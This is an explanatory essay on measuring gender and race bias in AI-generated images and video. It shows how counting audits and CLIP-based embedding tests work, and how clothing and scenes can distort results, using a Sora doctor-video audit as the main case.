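# How clothing, props and scenes distort measurements of gender and race bias in AI-generated images and video

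## What bias audits of generated people measure

A bias audit systematically tests whether a model that generates images or video from written prompts depicts social groups differently. *VEAT Quantifies Implicit Associations in Text-to-Video Generator Sora* (Sun, Saxon and colleagues, 2026) reports that viewers saw men in more than 27 of the 30 videos of a doctor made by OpenAI's Sora, but an automatic test of the same videos found practically no association between doctors and men.

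The two results come from the two kinds of method auditors use. In one, the auditor counts the men and women, or the people of each race, in a generator's output. In the other, the auditor converts each image or video into a list of numbers and checks whether that list is closer to the lists for men or those for women.

### Counting people

In a counting audit, the auditor writes a prompt that doesn't specify gender or race ("a photo of a surgeon"), runs it many times, labels the person in each result, and compares each group's share with a benchmark. *Gender Bias Evaluation in Text-to-image Generation* (Wu, Nakashima and Garcia, 2024) surveys where the labels come from. Some auditors use a face classifier, some use human annotators, and others use a vision-language model, which takes an image and a question and answers in text.

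In *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) measured gender bias in five image generators using 3,217 prompts about everyday life. They dropped images with no people and images that showed both men and women, which left about 2.3 million. They then divided the number of images labelled female by the number labelled female or male. Averaged over the five generators, the female share was about 88% for looking after babies and 3% for mowing lawns.

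Audits measure bias by comparing a group's share of the generated images with a baseline, and the choice of baseline can change which model looks less biased. In *Newer Is Not Fairer*, Gupta and Brown (2026) generated 8,000 images of 20 occupations with four successive versions of Stable Diffusion, a family of open image generators. The oldest and newest versions were almost equally far from an even split between women and men, at 28.9 and 29.1 points on average. When the same images and labels were compared with US workforce statistics, the newest version was clearly better, underrepresenting women by 20.4 points on average, compared with 27.1 for the oldest. Part of the reason is that the newest version generates more women in jobs that women mostly hold, which brings it closer to the workforce figures but further from an even split once women make up more than half of the images.

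Race has more than two categories, so auditors need a way to combine several gaps into one number. *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (Mucher, Pham and colleagues, 2026) uses the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions. Suppose the census gives 60% White, 20% Black and 20% Hispanic for some job, and a generator produces 80%, 5% and 15%. The differences are 20, 15 and 5 points, and half their sum is 20 points, or 0.20. A fifth of the images would have to change category to match the census. Mucher and colleagues ran 150 prompts a hundred times each on three generators and found average distances of 0.310 for Flux Schnell, 0.312 for Imagen 4 Fast and 0.452 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo.

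### Comparing embeddings

Counting assumes that each image belongs to exactly one group. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) argue in *T2IAT* that many images do not, because the person may be blurred or missing, or there may be several people. They also wanted to test for subtler links that counting people measures poorly, such as whether images of science look more like images of boys. So they compared the embeddings of whole images.

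An embedding is a list of numbers that a model uses to represent an image, and similar images get similar lists. Wang and colleagues, Sun and colleagues, and Mucher and colleagues all take their embeddings from CLIP, a widely used model that puts images and text into a shared space. Radford, Kim and colleagues trained CLIP on 400 million images with accompanying text from the internet (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). Each training step takes a batch of N images and their N texts, then pushes the embeddings of the N matching pairs together and those of the N² − N mismatched pairs apart.

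This procedure does not separate the person from the rest of the picture. If captions mention uniforms, offices and guitars, an embedding that is good at matching captions has to encode them. Mucher and colleagues give some direct evidence of how CLIP embeddings of whole images differ from embeddings of the faces alone. For each type, they measured how much more alike the images within a racial group were than images from different groups. For images from Imagen 4 Fast that their classifier labelled Asian, this gap was 0.106 in CLIP embeddings and 0.083 in face embeddings, which they interpret as similarity of style more than of face.

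Auditors usually compare two embeddings by cosine similarity, which treats each list of numbers as an arrow and takes the cosine of the angle between the two arrows. The similarity is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Real embeddings often have a thousand numbers or more, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. In this example, a doctor video has the embedding (3, 4), a video of a man has (4, 3) and a video of a woman has (0, 5). The similarity is the sum of the products of matching entries, divided by the product of the two arrows' lengths, which are all 5 here. Doctor and man score (12 + 12)/25 = 0.96, and doctor and woman score (0 + 20)/25 = 0.80, so the doctor video is more similar to the video of the man by 0.16.

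In an actual test, the doctor videos form the target set, and the videos of men and of women form two reference sets, *A* and *B*. Sun and colleagues put 30 five-second videos in each set and average the CLIP embeddings of 20 frames to get one embedding per video. Each target video *E* then gets the score

$$s(E,A,B)=\text{mean}_{a\in A}\cos(E,a)-\text{mean}_{b\in B}\cos(E,b)$$

which is positive if the video is more like the men and negative if it is more like the women.

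These scores tend to be tiny, and a raw 0.03 is hard to interpret by itself, so auditors report an effect size, *d*, which is the average score of the target set divided by the standard deviation of its scores. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If three doctor videos score 0.03, 0.01 and −0.01, the average is 0.01 and the standard deviation is 0.02, so *d* = 0.5, a medium association with men. If the same three people appeared in front of a backdrop that resembled the women's videos enough to lower each score by 0.01, the scores would be 0.02, 0 and −0.02, and *d* would be zero.

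Dividing by the standard deviation also makes *d* reflect how consistent a lean is, as well as how large. With two target sets, *d* is the gap between their average scores divided by the standard deviation. In Wang and colleagues' results for Stable Diffusion, musical instruments were closer than weapons to pleasant images by 0.015, with *d* = 0.53. Science was closer than the arts to male images by 0.019, a slightly larger gap, but *d* was only 0.19 because those scores were far more scattered.

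The method comes from a psychology experiment, the Implicit Association Test, which Anthony Greenwald and colleagues introduced in 1998. People sort words or pictures into categories as fast as they can. If they are quicker when flowers are grouped with "pleasant" and insects with "unpleasant" than the other way round, psychologists take that as a sign that they associate flowers with pleasant things and insects with unpleasant ones. *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* (Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016) replaced reaction times with cosine similarities between word embeddings and found the same association, with an effect size *d* of 1.50, against 1.35 in people. *Image Representations Learned With Unsupervised Pre-Training Contain Human-like Biases* (Steed and Caliskan, 2020) applied the formulas to embeddings of existing pictures,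 mostly photographs, and reproduced 8 of 15 human biases. Wang and colleagues then applied the method to generated images, and Sun and colleagues to generated video. In people, *d* reflects variation in response times, but in embeddings it reflects variation between words or clips, so Steed and Caliskan compare only the signs of their values with the human ones. They also warn that a non-significant result does not show that a model is free of bias.

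### Perceived gender and perceived race

Both families of methods can record only perceived gender and perceived race, the categories that a viewer or a classifier assigns from appearance. They cannot measure the actual gender or race of the people in the output, because those people do not exist. As Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues (2023) write in *Stable Bias*, fictive humans "have no inherent gender or ethnicity". Someone in a real photograph can tell a researcher how they identify, but there is no such way to check the label given to a generated person.

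People can perceive the same image differently. When two members of Mucher and colleagues' team labelled the same 300 images by race, their agreement was 0.786 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. That counts as substantial, but where they differed, no record exists to show which label was right. The choice of categories also affects the result. Girrbach and colleagues count only "female" and "male", so their ratio excludes any figure whose gender their model could not tell.

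Embedding tests have this problem too, even though nobody has to label the target videos, because their reference sets depend on the same categories. Sun and colleagues' "men" are whatever Sora produces when the prompt asks for a man, and Wang and colleagues' are whatever Stable Diffusion draws when the prompt includes a masculine word. If a generator tends to give women long hair and soft lighting, then hair and lighting become part of what the test measures.

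### Cues and confounds

A cue is any visible feature that can signal a group. Faces and bodies supply some cues, but many lie outside them:

- Attire and accessories, including glasses and (for want of a better place) hairstyle. Several generators tend to put women in skirts and men in suits, according to Wu, Nakashima and Garcia's survey.
- Props, meaning objects that a person holds or stands next to. In collections of real photographs, Steed and Caliskan note, flowers appear more often with women.
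- The scene. When Girrbach and colleagues' prompts placed "a person" in car-related locations, about 7% of the images showed women; in school settings such as a classroom it was 68%.
- Colour and framing, which covers lighting, dominant colours, crop and camera angle. *Dissecting and Mitigating Diffusion Bias via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) links side poses in generated images to both age and gender, since they often go with older men.

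A cue is a confound when it moves the measurement although it is not part of what the audit set out to measure. So the same skirt can be a confound in one audit and the finding in another. Wu, Nakashima and Garcia distinguish audits that ask which gender a neutral prompt produces from audits that ask what surroundings and objects a gendered prompt produces, and in the latter the clothes may be the whole point. (Whether attire should count as a confound when the prompt is "a doctor" is less obvious, and needs an argument.)

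Confounds distort a count by affecting how people are labelled. A vision-language model may well label a blurry figure in a nursery "female" because of the nursery. Girrbach and colleagues guard against this by cropping the image to each person before labelling, which removes most of the background but leaves clothing such as uniforms. In an embedding test, CLIP encodes the whole image directly, so anything in it can shift the score.

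Steed and Caliskan anticipated this problem, writing that their test assumes the pictures stand for the category of interest and "not some other, similar-looking categories". To make that assumption plausible, they collected several pictures for each concept and chose ones with a plain background. Someone auditing a generator cannot hand-pick pictures of doctors in the same way, because the audit tests which doctors the generator produces. Auditors have to use the prompt instead. Sun and colleagues ask for a face "on a gray background", and Mucher and colleagues ask for a symmetrical ID-style portrait with a clean background. Both prompts describe the scene and framing but don't mention clothes.

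### What people do with the number

Bias audits are often used to compare models. *Beyond the Prompt* (2025) compares six open-weight generators, all of which drew every nurse as a woman but differed considerably on other hospital jobs. Mucher and colleagues intend their audit for buyers, such as a school district choosing an image tool, and their results show that how models compare depends heavily on the measure. Flux Schnell and Imagen 4 Fast are equally far from the census, but Imagen's images are considerably more alike in CLIP embeddings (an average similarity of 0.592 against 0.500). Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo is furthest from the census but has the most varied skin tones. In *BAFIS*, Klassert, Ulges and Fu (2026) found that standard metrics correlated only partially with users' ratings of bias in five generators.

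Differences between models are often small enough for a modest confound to matter. Gupta and Brown call SDXL the most biased of the four Stable Diffusion versions they tested, with men in 81.0% of its images, compared with 77.0% for the oldest version. One of them checked 50 of the automatic gender labels by eye and found two wrong, an error rate of 4%, which matches the gap of 4 percentage points between the two models. Errors at that rate cannot explain the overall finding that 76.4% of the images show men. They also leave the ranking unchanged if they are equally common across all versions, but the ranking might not hold if the classifier mislabels people as male because of something typical of SDXL's images, such as hair or clothing.

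Audits can also test whether a fix works. Sun and colleagues added a sentence to their prompts asking Sora for unbiased output that does not rely on stereotypes. The scores for all the occupations and awards shifted towards women and Black people, including those for janitors and postal workers, jobs already stereotyped as Black. The researchers conclude that such prompts can make matters worse for groups that are already stereotyped. That may be right, but if the added sentence also changed how Sora dressed or lit people, those changes could account for some of the shift, and an effect size alone cannot show how much.

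Finally, people cite audits as evidence of harm. In *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization*, AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki (2024) found that Stable Diffusion XL mostly depicts nurses and secretaries as women and doctors, managers and professors as men. They argue that showing such images to millions of users may help to normalise the stereotypes. Arguments like this depend on accurate measurement. If a confound hides an association, a developer can cite an audit that found no bias, even though the generator depicts nearly all doctors as men. A confound can also create an association, and critics may then condemn a generator for gender or race bias when the audit was really measuring the backdrops in its images.

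## How a doctor's clothes hid a gender association in Sora videos

The doctor videos come from a larger audit in which Sun and colleagues made 3,660 videos with Sora. Sora did not accept prompts from programs at the time, so the researchers typed them in by hand. Each video was five seconds long, the shortest length Sora allowed. A typical prompt was "A video of the face of a doctor on a gray background", and most other prompts for people replaced "a doctor" with another job, an award or a social group.

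### From a video to an effect size

Each target video gets one score, *s*, which is positive if the video is closer to reference set *A* than to set *B*. What the researchers do with the scores depends on how many target sets they have. The Video Embedding Association Test, or VEAT, uses two, *X* and *Y*, and its effect size is

$$d=\frac{\text{mean}_{x\in X}\,s(x,A,B)-\text{mean}_{y\in Y}\,s(y,A,B)}{\sigma}$$

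where σ is the standard deviation of the scores of all 60 target videos. When the targets were flowers and insects and the references were pleasant and unpleasant things (videos of "love" and "heaven", of "filth" and "murder"), *d* was 1.54 in favour of flowers. With women and men as the targets, *d* was 1.07 in favour of women.

A permutation test checks whether a gap of that size could be due to chance. It pools the 60 target videos and splits them at random into two new sets of 30. The *p* value is the share of splits that produce a larger gap than the real one. (There are about 10¹⁷ ways to split 60 videos, so in practice a program tries a sample of them.) Sun and colleagues compared African American women with European American women on pleasantness and found a *d* of 0.24 and a *p* of 0.351. Because roughly a third of random splits produced a larger gap than the real one, they reported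 no significant difference.

VEAT can only compare one target set with another. *Large scale analysis of gender bias and sexism in song lyrics* (2022) points out that the original test for words combines two targets into one number, which loses each target's own association. If doctors and engineers were equally associated with men, a VEAT comparing the two would give zero. Schröder, Schulz and colleagues (2024) prove in *Semantic Properties of cosine based bias scores for word embeddings* that the two-target *d* always lies between −2 and 2, and that it can be zero even when individual scores are not.

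For jobs and awards, Sun and colleagues therefore use a single-category version, SC-VEAT, which calculates an effect size for one target set, such as the 30 doctor videos, without a second job for comparison. An effect size of zero should then mean that the doctors are as close to the women as to the men.

To validate SC-VEAT, the researchers generated videos of ten themes from OASIS, a collection of photographs that people have rated for pleasantness. The effect sizes correlated with the ratings at 0.91, and all ten had the right sign. But the effect size was 0.09 for penguins and 0.47 for lakes, even though people rated them almost equally pleasant (6.21 and 6.41). Because five of the themes were very pleasant and five very unpleasant, the correlation could be high even if the test was badly off for one of them.

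### The count and the score

Human annotators saw men in more than 27 of the 30 videos for doctors, and the same was true for engineers and software developers. Thirty videos is a small sample, so Sora's long-run rate is uncertain. If we cautiously take the count as 27, or 90%, the 95% confidence interval for that rate is about 74% to 97% (by Wilson's method, which works well for small samples and for shares near 100%).

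For doctors, that is well above the share of men in the profession. In the US figures that Sun and colleagues collected for 2024, women were 36.7% of doctors, so about 63% were men. If Sora drew men at that rate, a set of 30 would contain 27 or more men about once in a thousand tries. Using 2025 figures makes little difference. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' table *Employed people by detailed occupation, sex, race, and Hispanic or Latino ethnicity* for that year has no single line for doctors, but women were 25.9% of surgeons and 41.7% of the far larger group of "other physicians", or roughly 40% of the two groups combined.

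The same comparison gives much weaker evidence against Sora for the other two jobs. Men are 85.5% of engineers and 79.9% of software developers in the 2024 figures, and both shares fall inside the interval. Sora's engineers and developers are overwhelmingly men, but 30 videos are too few to show that the share of men is higher than in the real workforce.

SC-VEAT should still have given all three jobs a strong association with men, because its zero point does not depend on the workforce. In their main text, Sun and colleagues report effect sizes between 0 and 0.5, which they call small to medium. Their appendix gives the doctor figure as −0.04, which is just outside that range and, if anything, a slight association with women. The discrepancy is too small to affect the argument. The −0.04 figure appears only in the longer version of the paper, because the version published in the proceedings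 of a 2026 conference has no appendix.

With 30 videos, the standard error of an effect size near zero is about 0.18, so the 95% interval around −0.04 runs from roughly −0.40 to 0.32. That range is consistent with a small association with men, but not with the large one expected from 27 men out of 30.

The researchers checked their scores against human judgment, but in a way that could miss a result like this. They tested whether the two agreed in direction, with a positive gender score matching a majority of men, and reported agreement for the jobs and awards with significant biases. When a job's gender association disappears from the score, its bias is not significant, so the check leaves out the jobs where the test has failed in this way.

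Sun and colleagues think "clothing, glasses, or other visual artifacts linked to the target" hid the association. To test this, they replaced the reference sets of men and women in general with faces of "a male doctor" and "a female doctor", which Sora again generated on a grey background. When they measured the doctor videos against these new sets, the effect size rose above 0.8, with *p* below 0.01.

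### How clothing gets into a gender score

Schröder and colleagues worked on word embeddings, but their algebra holds for any list of numbers. They rewrite the score as

$$s(t,A,B)=\cos(t,\hat a-\hat b)\,\lVert \hat a-\hat b\rVert$$

where *t* is the target and *â* and *b̂* are the averages of the two reference sets, after scaling every reference embedding to length one. So the score depends on how far the target points in the direction that leads from the average woman to the average man. Anything on which the two averages agree, such as a grey background, is missing from that direction. Anything on which they differ is part of it, whether or not it has to do with gender.

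For this reason, Schröder and colleagues require each item in one reference set to have a counterpart in the other that differs only in group membership. The words "he" and "she" easily meet this requirement, but the men and women in Sora's videos will also differ in hair, necklines, make-up and perhaps lighting.

Suppose each embedding has three numbers. The first measures how masculine the face looks, the second how pale the clothes are, and the third everything else. Real embeddings don't separate features this neatly. The average embedding is (2, 1, 2) for men and (−1, 2, 2) for women, so the women happen to wear paler clothes on average. A male doctor in a white coat has the embedding (2, 6, 3).

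The reference embeddings have length 3 and the doctor's has length 7. The doctor's similarity is (4 + 6 + 6)/21 to the man and (−2 + 12 + 6)/21 to the woman. Both equal 16/21, so the score is zero. The white coat shifts the score toward the woman by as much as the masculine face shifts it toward the man.

If we replace the references with a male doctor, (2, 6, 3), and a female doctor in the same coat, (−2, 6, 3), the similarities become (4 + 36 + 9)/49 = 1 and (−4 + 36 + 9)/49 ≈ 0.84. The video is therefore more similar to the male doctor by 0.16. The coat contributes 36 to both sums, so it cancels when we subtract them. Matched reference sets control for the coat by including it on both sides of the comparison, even though it is still in the video.

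### How large the shift has to be

Two or three made-up embeddings show that cancellation is possible, but not how much clothing it takes to wipe out a lopsided count. For that we can use an equally invented model of the scores:

$$s=0.03\times\text{gender}+\text{attire shift}+\text{noise}$$

Gender is +1 for a man and −1 for a woman, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01, and the attire shift is the same for every video in the set.

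With men coded as +1 and women as −1, the average gender of 28 men and 2 women is 26/30. Without an attire shift, the mean score is therefore 0.03 × 26/30 = 0.026. The mixture of men and women contributes 0.000224 to the variance and the noise contributes 0.0001, so the standard deviation is 0.018. The effect size is 0.026/0.018, or 1.44.

If the doctors' clothes lower every score by 0.0267, the mean falls to −0.0007. A constant shift doesn't change the standard deviation, so *d* falls to −0.04. In matched reference sets, both sides wear the same clothes, so the shift cancels out and *d* returns to about 1.4. These figures and the two other cases in the table all come from the same invented model.

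| Men and women in the set | Attire shift | Mean score | Standard deviation | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 and 2 | none | 0.0260 | 0.0180 | 1.44 |
| 28 and 2 | −0.0267 | −0.0007 | 0.0180 | −0.04 |
| 19 and 11 | none | 0.0080 | 0.0306 | 0.26 |
| 15 and 15 | +0.0267 | 0.0267 | 0.0316 | 0.84 |

The shift in the second row was chosen to reproduce Sora's −0.04, so the match is not evidence that clothes were responsible. The model shows only how strong the effect of clothing would have to be. Replacing a man with a woman changes a score by 0.06, so the doctor's outfit would have to change it by a bit less than half as much. That does not seem far-fetched for an embedding of a whole image.

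In the last row, a job split evenly between men and women has a large association with men because the workers' clothes resemble the reference men's. When the same 15 men and 15 women wear the doctors' outfits, *d* becomes −0.84, a large association with women. An auditor who looked only at the effect sizes would report a serious bias in either case, even though the generator produced equal numbers of women and men.

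Comparisons between generators can also be misleading. Suppose one generator draws 28 male doctors and 2 female ones, all in white coats, while another draws 19 and 11 and dresses them like everybody else. The first scores −0.04 and the second 0.26, so the second appears more biased by this measure, even though its proportions are close to those of real US doctors.

A costume can also change the result most for the jobs that a generator stereotypes most heavily, because those sets are mostly one gender. The same shift of 0.0267 changes *d* by 0.84 in an evenly split set but by 1.48 in a set of 28 men and 2 women. Scores are less spread out in the second set, and calculating *d* involves dividing by that spread.

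Adding a second target set sometimes helps. If nurses wear clothes similar to the doctors' and the nurse set has 2 men and 28 women, the clothing shifts both sets equally. The shift cancels in the two-target test, which gives *d* = 1.64. But this result measures only the difference between doctors and nurses, so comparing doctors with equally male surgeons in the same coats would give zero.

### How well the explanation holds up

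The strongest evidence for some kind of confound is that the effect size recovered when only the reference sets changed. This rules out several other explanations, including that CLIP can't tell men from women in these videos.

It also makes it unlikely that averaging the frames hid the gender association. Sun and colleagues averaged the frames in the same way for both tests, and the information about gender was evidently still there when they compared the doctors with other doctors. Averaging 20 frames loses the order of events and can dilute a detail that is visible only briefly, but the faces hardly move, so there was little to lose. Even for searching long videos, which is harder, more elaborate ways of combining CLIP's frame embeddings had had limited success in beating a plain average, according to Bain, Nagrani and colleagues in *A CLIP-Hitchhiker's Guide to Long Video Retrieval*.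 Their own improvement was still an average, with weights that depend on the search query.

The evidence that clothes are the confound is much weaker than the evidence that a confound exists. Male and female doctors may share a coat and a stethoscope, but they may also share an age, an expression, lighting and a way of facing the camera. Matched reference sets cancel all of these. If Sora's "man" is typically 30 and its "doctor" typically 50, the control would work just as well and the coat might be irrelevant. Sun and colleagues did not remove or replace any garment or accessory, so nobody can tell from their results which one mattered, if any did.

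The direction of the shift is also unexplained. The paper describes the attire as "gender-coded", but attire that CLIP links with men would have raised the doctors' score. The doctors' appearance can hide an association with men only if it shifts the score towards women. Perhaps Sora's women wear paler or smarter tops than its men, or perhaps CLIP links medical clothing with nurses, and nurses with women. Both are guesses. The cause might lie mostly in the reference videos, because if Sora dresses "a man" in a dark T-shirt, almost any professional clothing will look less like the men's.

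The results for software developers further weaken the white coat explanation. Developers have no standard uniform, yet they also scored below 0.5, with at least as many men as assumed in the cautious count. Each job may have its own interfering cue, or all three may share one, such as glasses or age. The general "man" and "woman" videos may also be a poor baseline for professionals of any sort. The matched comparison might have helped to decide between these explanations. Sun and colleagues write that they ran it for all three jobs, but they give a result only for doctors.

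The matched test may itself be biased. If Sora's default doctor is a man, the prompts "a doctor" and "a male doctor" will produce nearly the same video, including the haircut and lighting. "A female doctor" is a less usual request and may produce a video in a different style. The doctor videos would then resemble the male doctor videos partly because both share Sora's default style, and *d* would overstate the role of gender. A male default is also evidence of bias, but it is different from the association the test is supposed to measure.

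The existing videos would be enough for two useful checks, neither of which Sun and colleagues report:

- Score the "male doctor" and "female doctor" videos against the general men and women. If something about doctors pulls towards women, male doctors should land near zero and female doctors far on the women's side. In the invented model the averages would be 0.0033 and −0.0567, and the point halfway between them is the attire shift, −0.0267.
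- Look up the few videos in the neutral doctor set that annotators did not label as men. Against matched references, any women among them should score on the women's side. If they score as male along with everyone else, the test is picking up the style of Sora's default doctor.

The first check would measure the size of the confound and the second would show whether the control measures gender, though neither would single out a garment.

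The definition of *d* also needs checking. Sun and colleagues give a formula for the two-target effect size but describe the single-target one only in words, as the average difference compared with its standard deviation across the target videos. Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan's test for a single word instead divides the difference by the spread of that word's similarities to all the reference words. The two versions always have the same sign but can differ a lot in size.

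The OASIS results give some reason to wonder which version the researchers used. Thirty videos of a rainbow should be very similar, and if they all leaned towards "pleasant", dividing by their small spread would give a large number. The reported value is 0.50. If the scores follow a bell curve, the definition in the text would then imply that about 31% of the rainbow videos were closer to "murder" and "filth" than to "love" and "heaven". That is possible, since CLIP's similarities can be strange, but anyone repeating the study should check the definition in the code repository the researchers link to. With a different denominator, there would still be a contrast between the results reported as −0.04 and more than 0.8, provided the researchers used the same denominator for both, but the labels "small" and "large" might no longer apply.

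Their significance test for a single set is also unclear. They describe it as permuting the videos in the target set, but reordering 30 scores doesn't change their sum. The test must shuffle something else, perhaps the "man" and "woman" labels on the reference videos. The *p* value for the matched doctor test is hard to interpret unless we know what was shuffled.

Even if the details are correct, matched references take a lot of work. Each job needs 60 new videos, so the 17 jobs in the study would need 1,020, with the prompts typed in by hand. A single pair of reference sets places nurses and lawyers on the same line from "woman" to "man". Matched sets place nurses on a line between female and male nurses, and lawyers on a line between female and male lawyers. The effect sizes then describe each job more fairly but are harder to compare across jobs, because those lines can point in different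 directions.

Sun and colleagues report no matched test for race. All five jobs they class as stereotypically Black, including postal worker, bus driver and security guard, were closer to European Americans, by 0.27 on average. Several of these jobs involve uniforms, which could explain some of that lean or hide a larger one, depending on what the people in the two race reference sets wore.

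## Deciding whether clothing is a confound or part of the bias

Clothing may have hidden a gender association in Sun and colleagues' doctor videos, but in a study of how Sora dresses doctors, the same clothing would be the finding. An auditor therefore has to decide what to measure before deciding how to handle clothing.

In an invented example, a generator makes 100 images for the prompt "a hospital worker", 50 of men and 50 of women. In these images, 40 of the men and 10 of the women wear white coats, and everyone else wears scrubs. An auditor could ask four questions about these images, and the same four about race.

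| Quantity | Question about the hospital workers | What to do about attire |
|---|---|---|
| Who is depicted | What share are women? | Let it vary, but keep it from swaying the labels |
| How each group is dressed and placed | Do men get white coats more often? | Measure it |
| How far the whole picture resembles a group | Do the men look more like doctors than the women do? | Leave it in for a claim about the picture, control it for a claim about the person |
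| How a viewer or model responds to perceived gender or race | Would a viewer take a woman for a nurse and a man for a doctor if both wore the same coat? | Hold it fixed |

On the first question, the generator looks perfectly balanced. If the auditor tried to make the comparison fairer by counting only people in white coats, 40 out of 50 would be men, and the generator would seem heavily biased. That figure is correct, but it reflects who gets the coats, which is the second question. The generator puts 80% of the men and 20% of the women in white coats, a gap of 60 percentage points.

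Answering the third question requires an embedding test, here one that compares pictures of men and women with pictures of two jobs. Suppose each hospital worker gets a score for looking more like a doctor than a nurse. A white coat adds 0.05 to the score and a masculine appearance adds 0.01. If 80% of the men and 20% of the women wear white coats, the men average 0.05 and the women 0.01. The full gap of 0.04 is the right answer for an auditor who wants to know what the whole picture conveys, but only 0.01 of it supports a claim about faces and bodies.

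The fourth question is whether gender influences the person or model labeling the images. If a vision-language model labels most of the men "doctor" and most of the women "nurse", the difference could come entirely from who is wearing a white coat, which is a sensible reason for the label. Only a comparison of men and women in the same clothes can show whether gender also affects the labels.

### How the prompt reaches the score

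The prompt affects which person appears. It also affects the clothing, since "hospital worker" calls for hospital clothes whoever wears them. The person affects the clothing too, if the generator gives men and women different clothes for the same prompt. Both the person and the clothing affect the score.

Hester and Hehman (2023), in *Dress is a Fundamental Component of Person Perception*, point out that people choose clothes to emphasise or play down features of their bodies. Among real people, this choice is the path from person to attire. An image generator instead produces the face and the clothes together, so the path means only that the clothes would change if the prompt asked for a woman instead of a man.

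Clothing can confound a comparison of men and women when their images come from different prompts. Suppose an auditor pools images from the prompts "a doctor" and "a nurse", then compares the men with the women. The doctor prompt may produce both more men and more white coats, so the men in the pool would wear white coats more often even if the generator dressed male and female doctors identically. Comparing men and women within a single prompt solves this problem, because any remaining difference in clothing is associated with the person's gender rather than the prompt.

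Clothing is a mediator when part of the person's effect on the score passes through it. *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020) discusses a case from the 1970s, when the University of California, Berkeley admitted 44% of men who applied to its graduate school and 35% of women. Within departments the gap vanished, because women applied more often to the more competitive ones. Department choice is the mediator here, and holding it fixed makes sense if the question is whether each department treated its male and female applicants alike, but would be a mistake if the question is how much worse women fared at the university as a whole.

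Controlling for a mediator that is part of the bias is over-adjustment, and it removes real bias from the result. Suppose the auditor matches the male and female hospital workers on whether they wear white coats. Only 10 women wear one, so only 10 of the 40 men in coats can stay. Only 10 men wear scrubs, so only 10 of the 40 women in scrubs can stay. That leaves 20 men and 20 women, with half of each group in coats. The 60 discarded images, 30 of men in coats and 30 of women in scrubs, made up the whole stereotype. Without them, the gap in the doctor score falls from 0.04 to 0.01. The 0.03 drop is the 60-point gap in coats multiplied by the 0.05 that a coat adds to the score. A regression that adjusts for coats would remove the same 0.03 without discarding any images, so the loss would be harder to notice.

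The matched reference sets in the Sora study control for less, because they cancel only what male and female doctors have in common. If Sora also dresses female doctors differently from male ones, that difference stays in the score, so the corrected effect size may still partly reflect gendered differences in clothing.

Over-adjustment can also weaken the contrast the auditor wants to study. Rose (2022), in *A Constructivist Perspective on Empirical Discrimination Research*, gives an example from US wage data. The wage gap between Black and white workers shrinks considerably after controls for education, geography and aptitude scores. But those controls also shrink the differences between the groups in skin shade and in how likely listeners are to hear a speaker as Black, so the adjusted comparison is between people whose perceived race differs less. Rose calculates that the controls would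 have reduced the wage gap by 40% less if distinctive speech determined social identity.

Something similar could happen with generated people. If a man and a woman both wear a surgical cap, mask and gown, many viewers won't know which is which, so finding that viewers treat them alike would show very little about gender. An auditor who holds attire fixed should check that viewers still see a clear difference in gender or race.

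### The case for removing attire

An auditor's claim that a generator associates doctors with men is wrong if the score behind it reflects coats rather than gender. A generator that draws too few women also needs a different fix from one that puts women in scrubs, and a developer can't tell which problem to fix from a score that mixes the two.

Research on discrimination has long relied on this kind of separation. In an experiment published in 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers résumés with randomly assigned names that sounded either Black or white. Résumés with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks, as Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025) recount in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*. Because the names were assigned at random, differences in qualifications could not explain the gap. An image version would show viewers the same coat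 on a man and on a woman and compare their responses.

Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, defends experiments that change the name on a job application. The name matters because employers take it as a signal of race, and experimenters can replace it with one the applicant would plausibly have had if they were of another race, without settling what race is. Weinberger compares race with the authenticity of a painting, which clearly affects the price even though nobody can turn a forgery into an original to test it. A researcher can still change what buyers believe about the painting and see what they offer.

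But Weinberger's argument does not always favour holding clothes fixed. Another example, borrowed from Kohler-Hausmann, is an imaginary society in which Royals wear purple capes and carry sticks, and everyone else steps off the pavement to let them pass. To test whether people defer to Royals, Weinberger would give a cape and stick to someone who isn't a Royal. The clothes signal status in this society, so a researcher who controlled for capes would find no deference to Royals.

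It is also hard to separate a person's attire from the person. Hester and Hehman use a definition of dress that covers anything added to the body and any modification of it, including make-up and hairstyles. An auditor who removed all of that would be left with little more than bone structure, skin and build. Most auditors will want to remove less, and they need a reason for what they keep.

### The case for leaving it in

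Hu and Kohler-Hausmann object to the idea that sex is a separate thing whose effects a researcher can isolate. Their paper is about people and the decisions institutions make about them. Standard causal models assume modularity, meaning that a researcher can change one path and leave the others as they were. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that this assumption fails for social categories because many of the supposed effects of sex are part of what sex means in society.

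They explain the point with religion. It makes no sense to measure the effect of being Catholic while controlling for belief in the resurrection, because that belief is part of what Catholicism is. They argue that in the Berkeley case, mathematics seems male partly because more men than women apply to study it. Holding department choice fixed therefore removes part of what makes sex discrimination a concern.

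They add the example of an admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes. The officer is irrational and perhaps unkind, but nobody would call this discrimination in the usual sense, because no wider pattern of treatment depends on earlobes. If sex were only a bodily trait, preferring one sex wouldn't be discrimination in that sense either.

This reasoning applies fairly well to generated images. A generated woman has no identity beyond her appearance, so any gender she has must consist of visible cues, and it isn't obvious why a jaw should count but not a skirt. The earlobe example also applies. Few people would object if a generator gave male and female hospital workers different faces but the same jobs, clothes and poses, though they might well object if it dressed the men as doctors and the women as their assistants.

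But the argument doesn't show that any particular garment is part of gender. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann note that papal infallibility might not be essential to Catholicism, and they argue only about what follows if it is. There is good reason to count a skirt as part of how pictures portray women, and none to count a grey backdrop. A white coat falls somewhere in between. It is a sign of a profession, but so is a mathematics degree, and a generator that gives white coats mostly to men is treating the coats as male.

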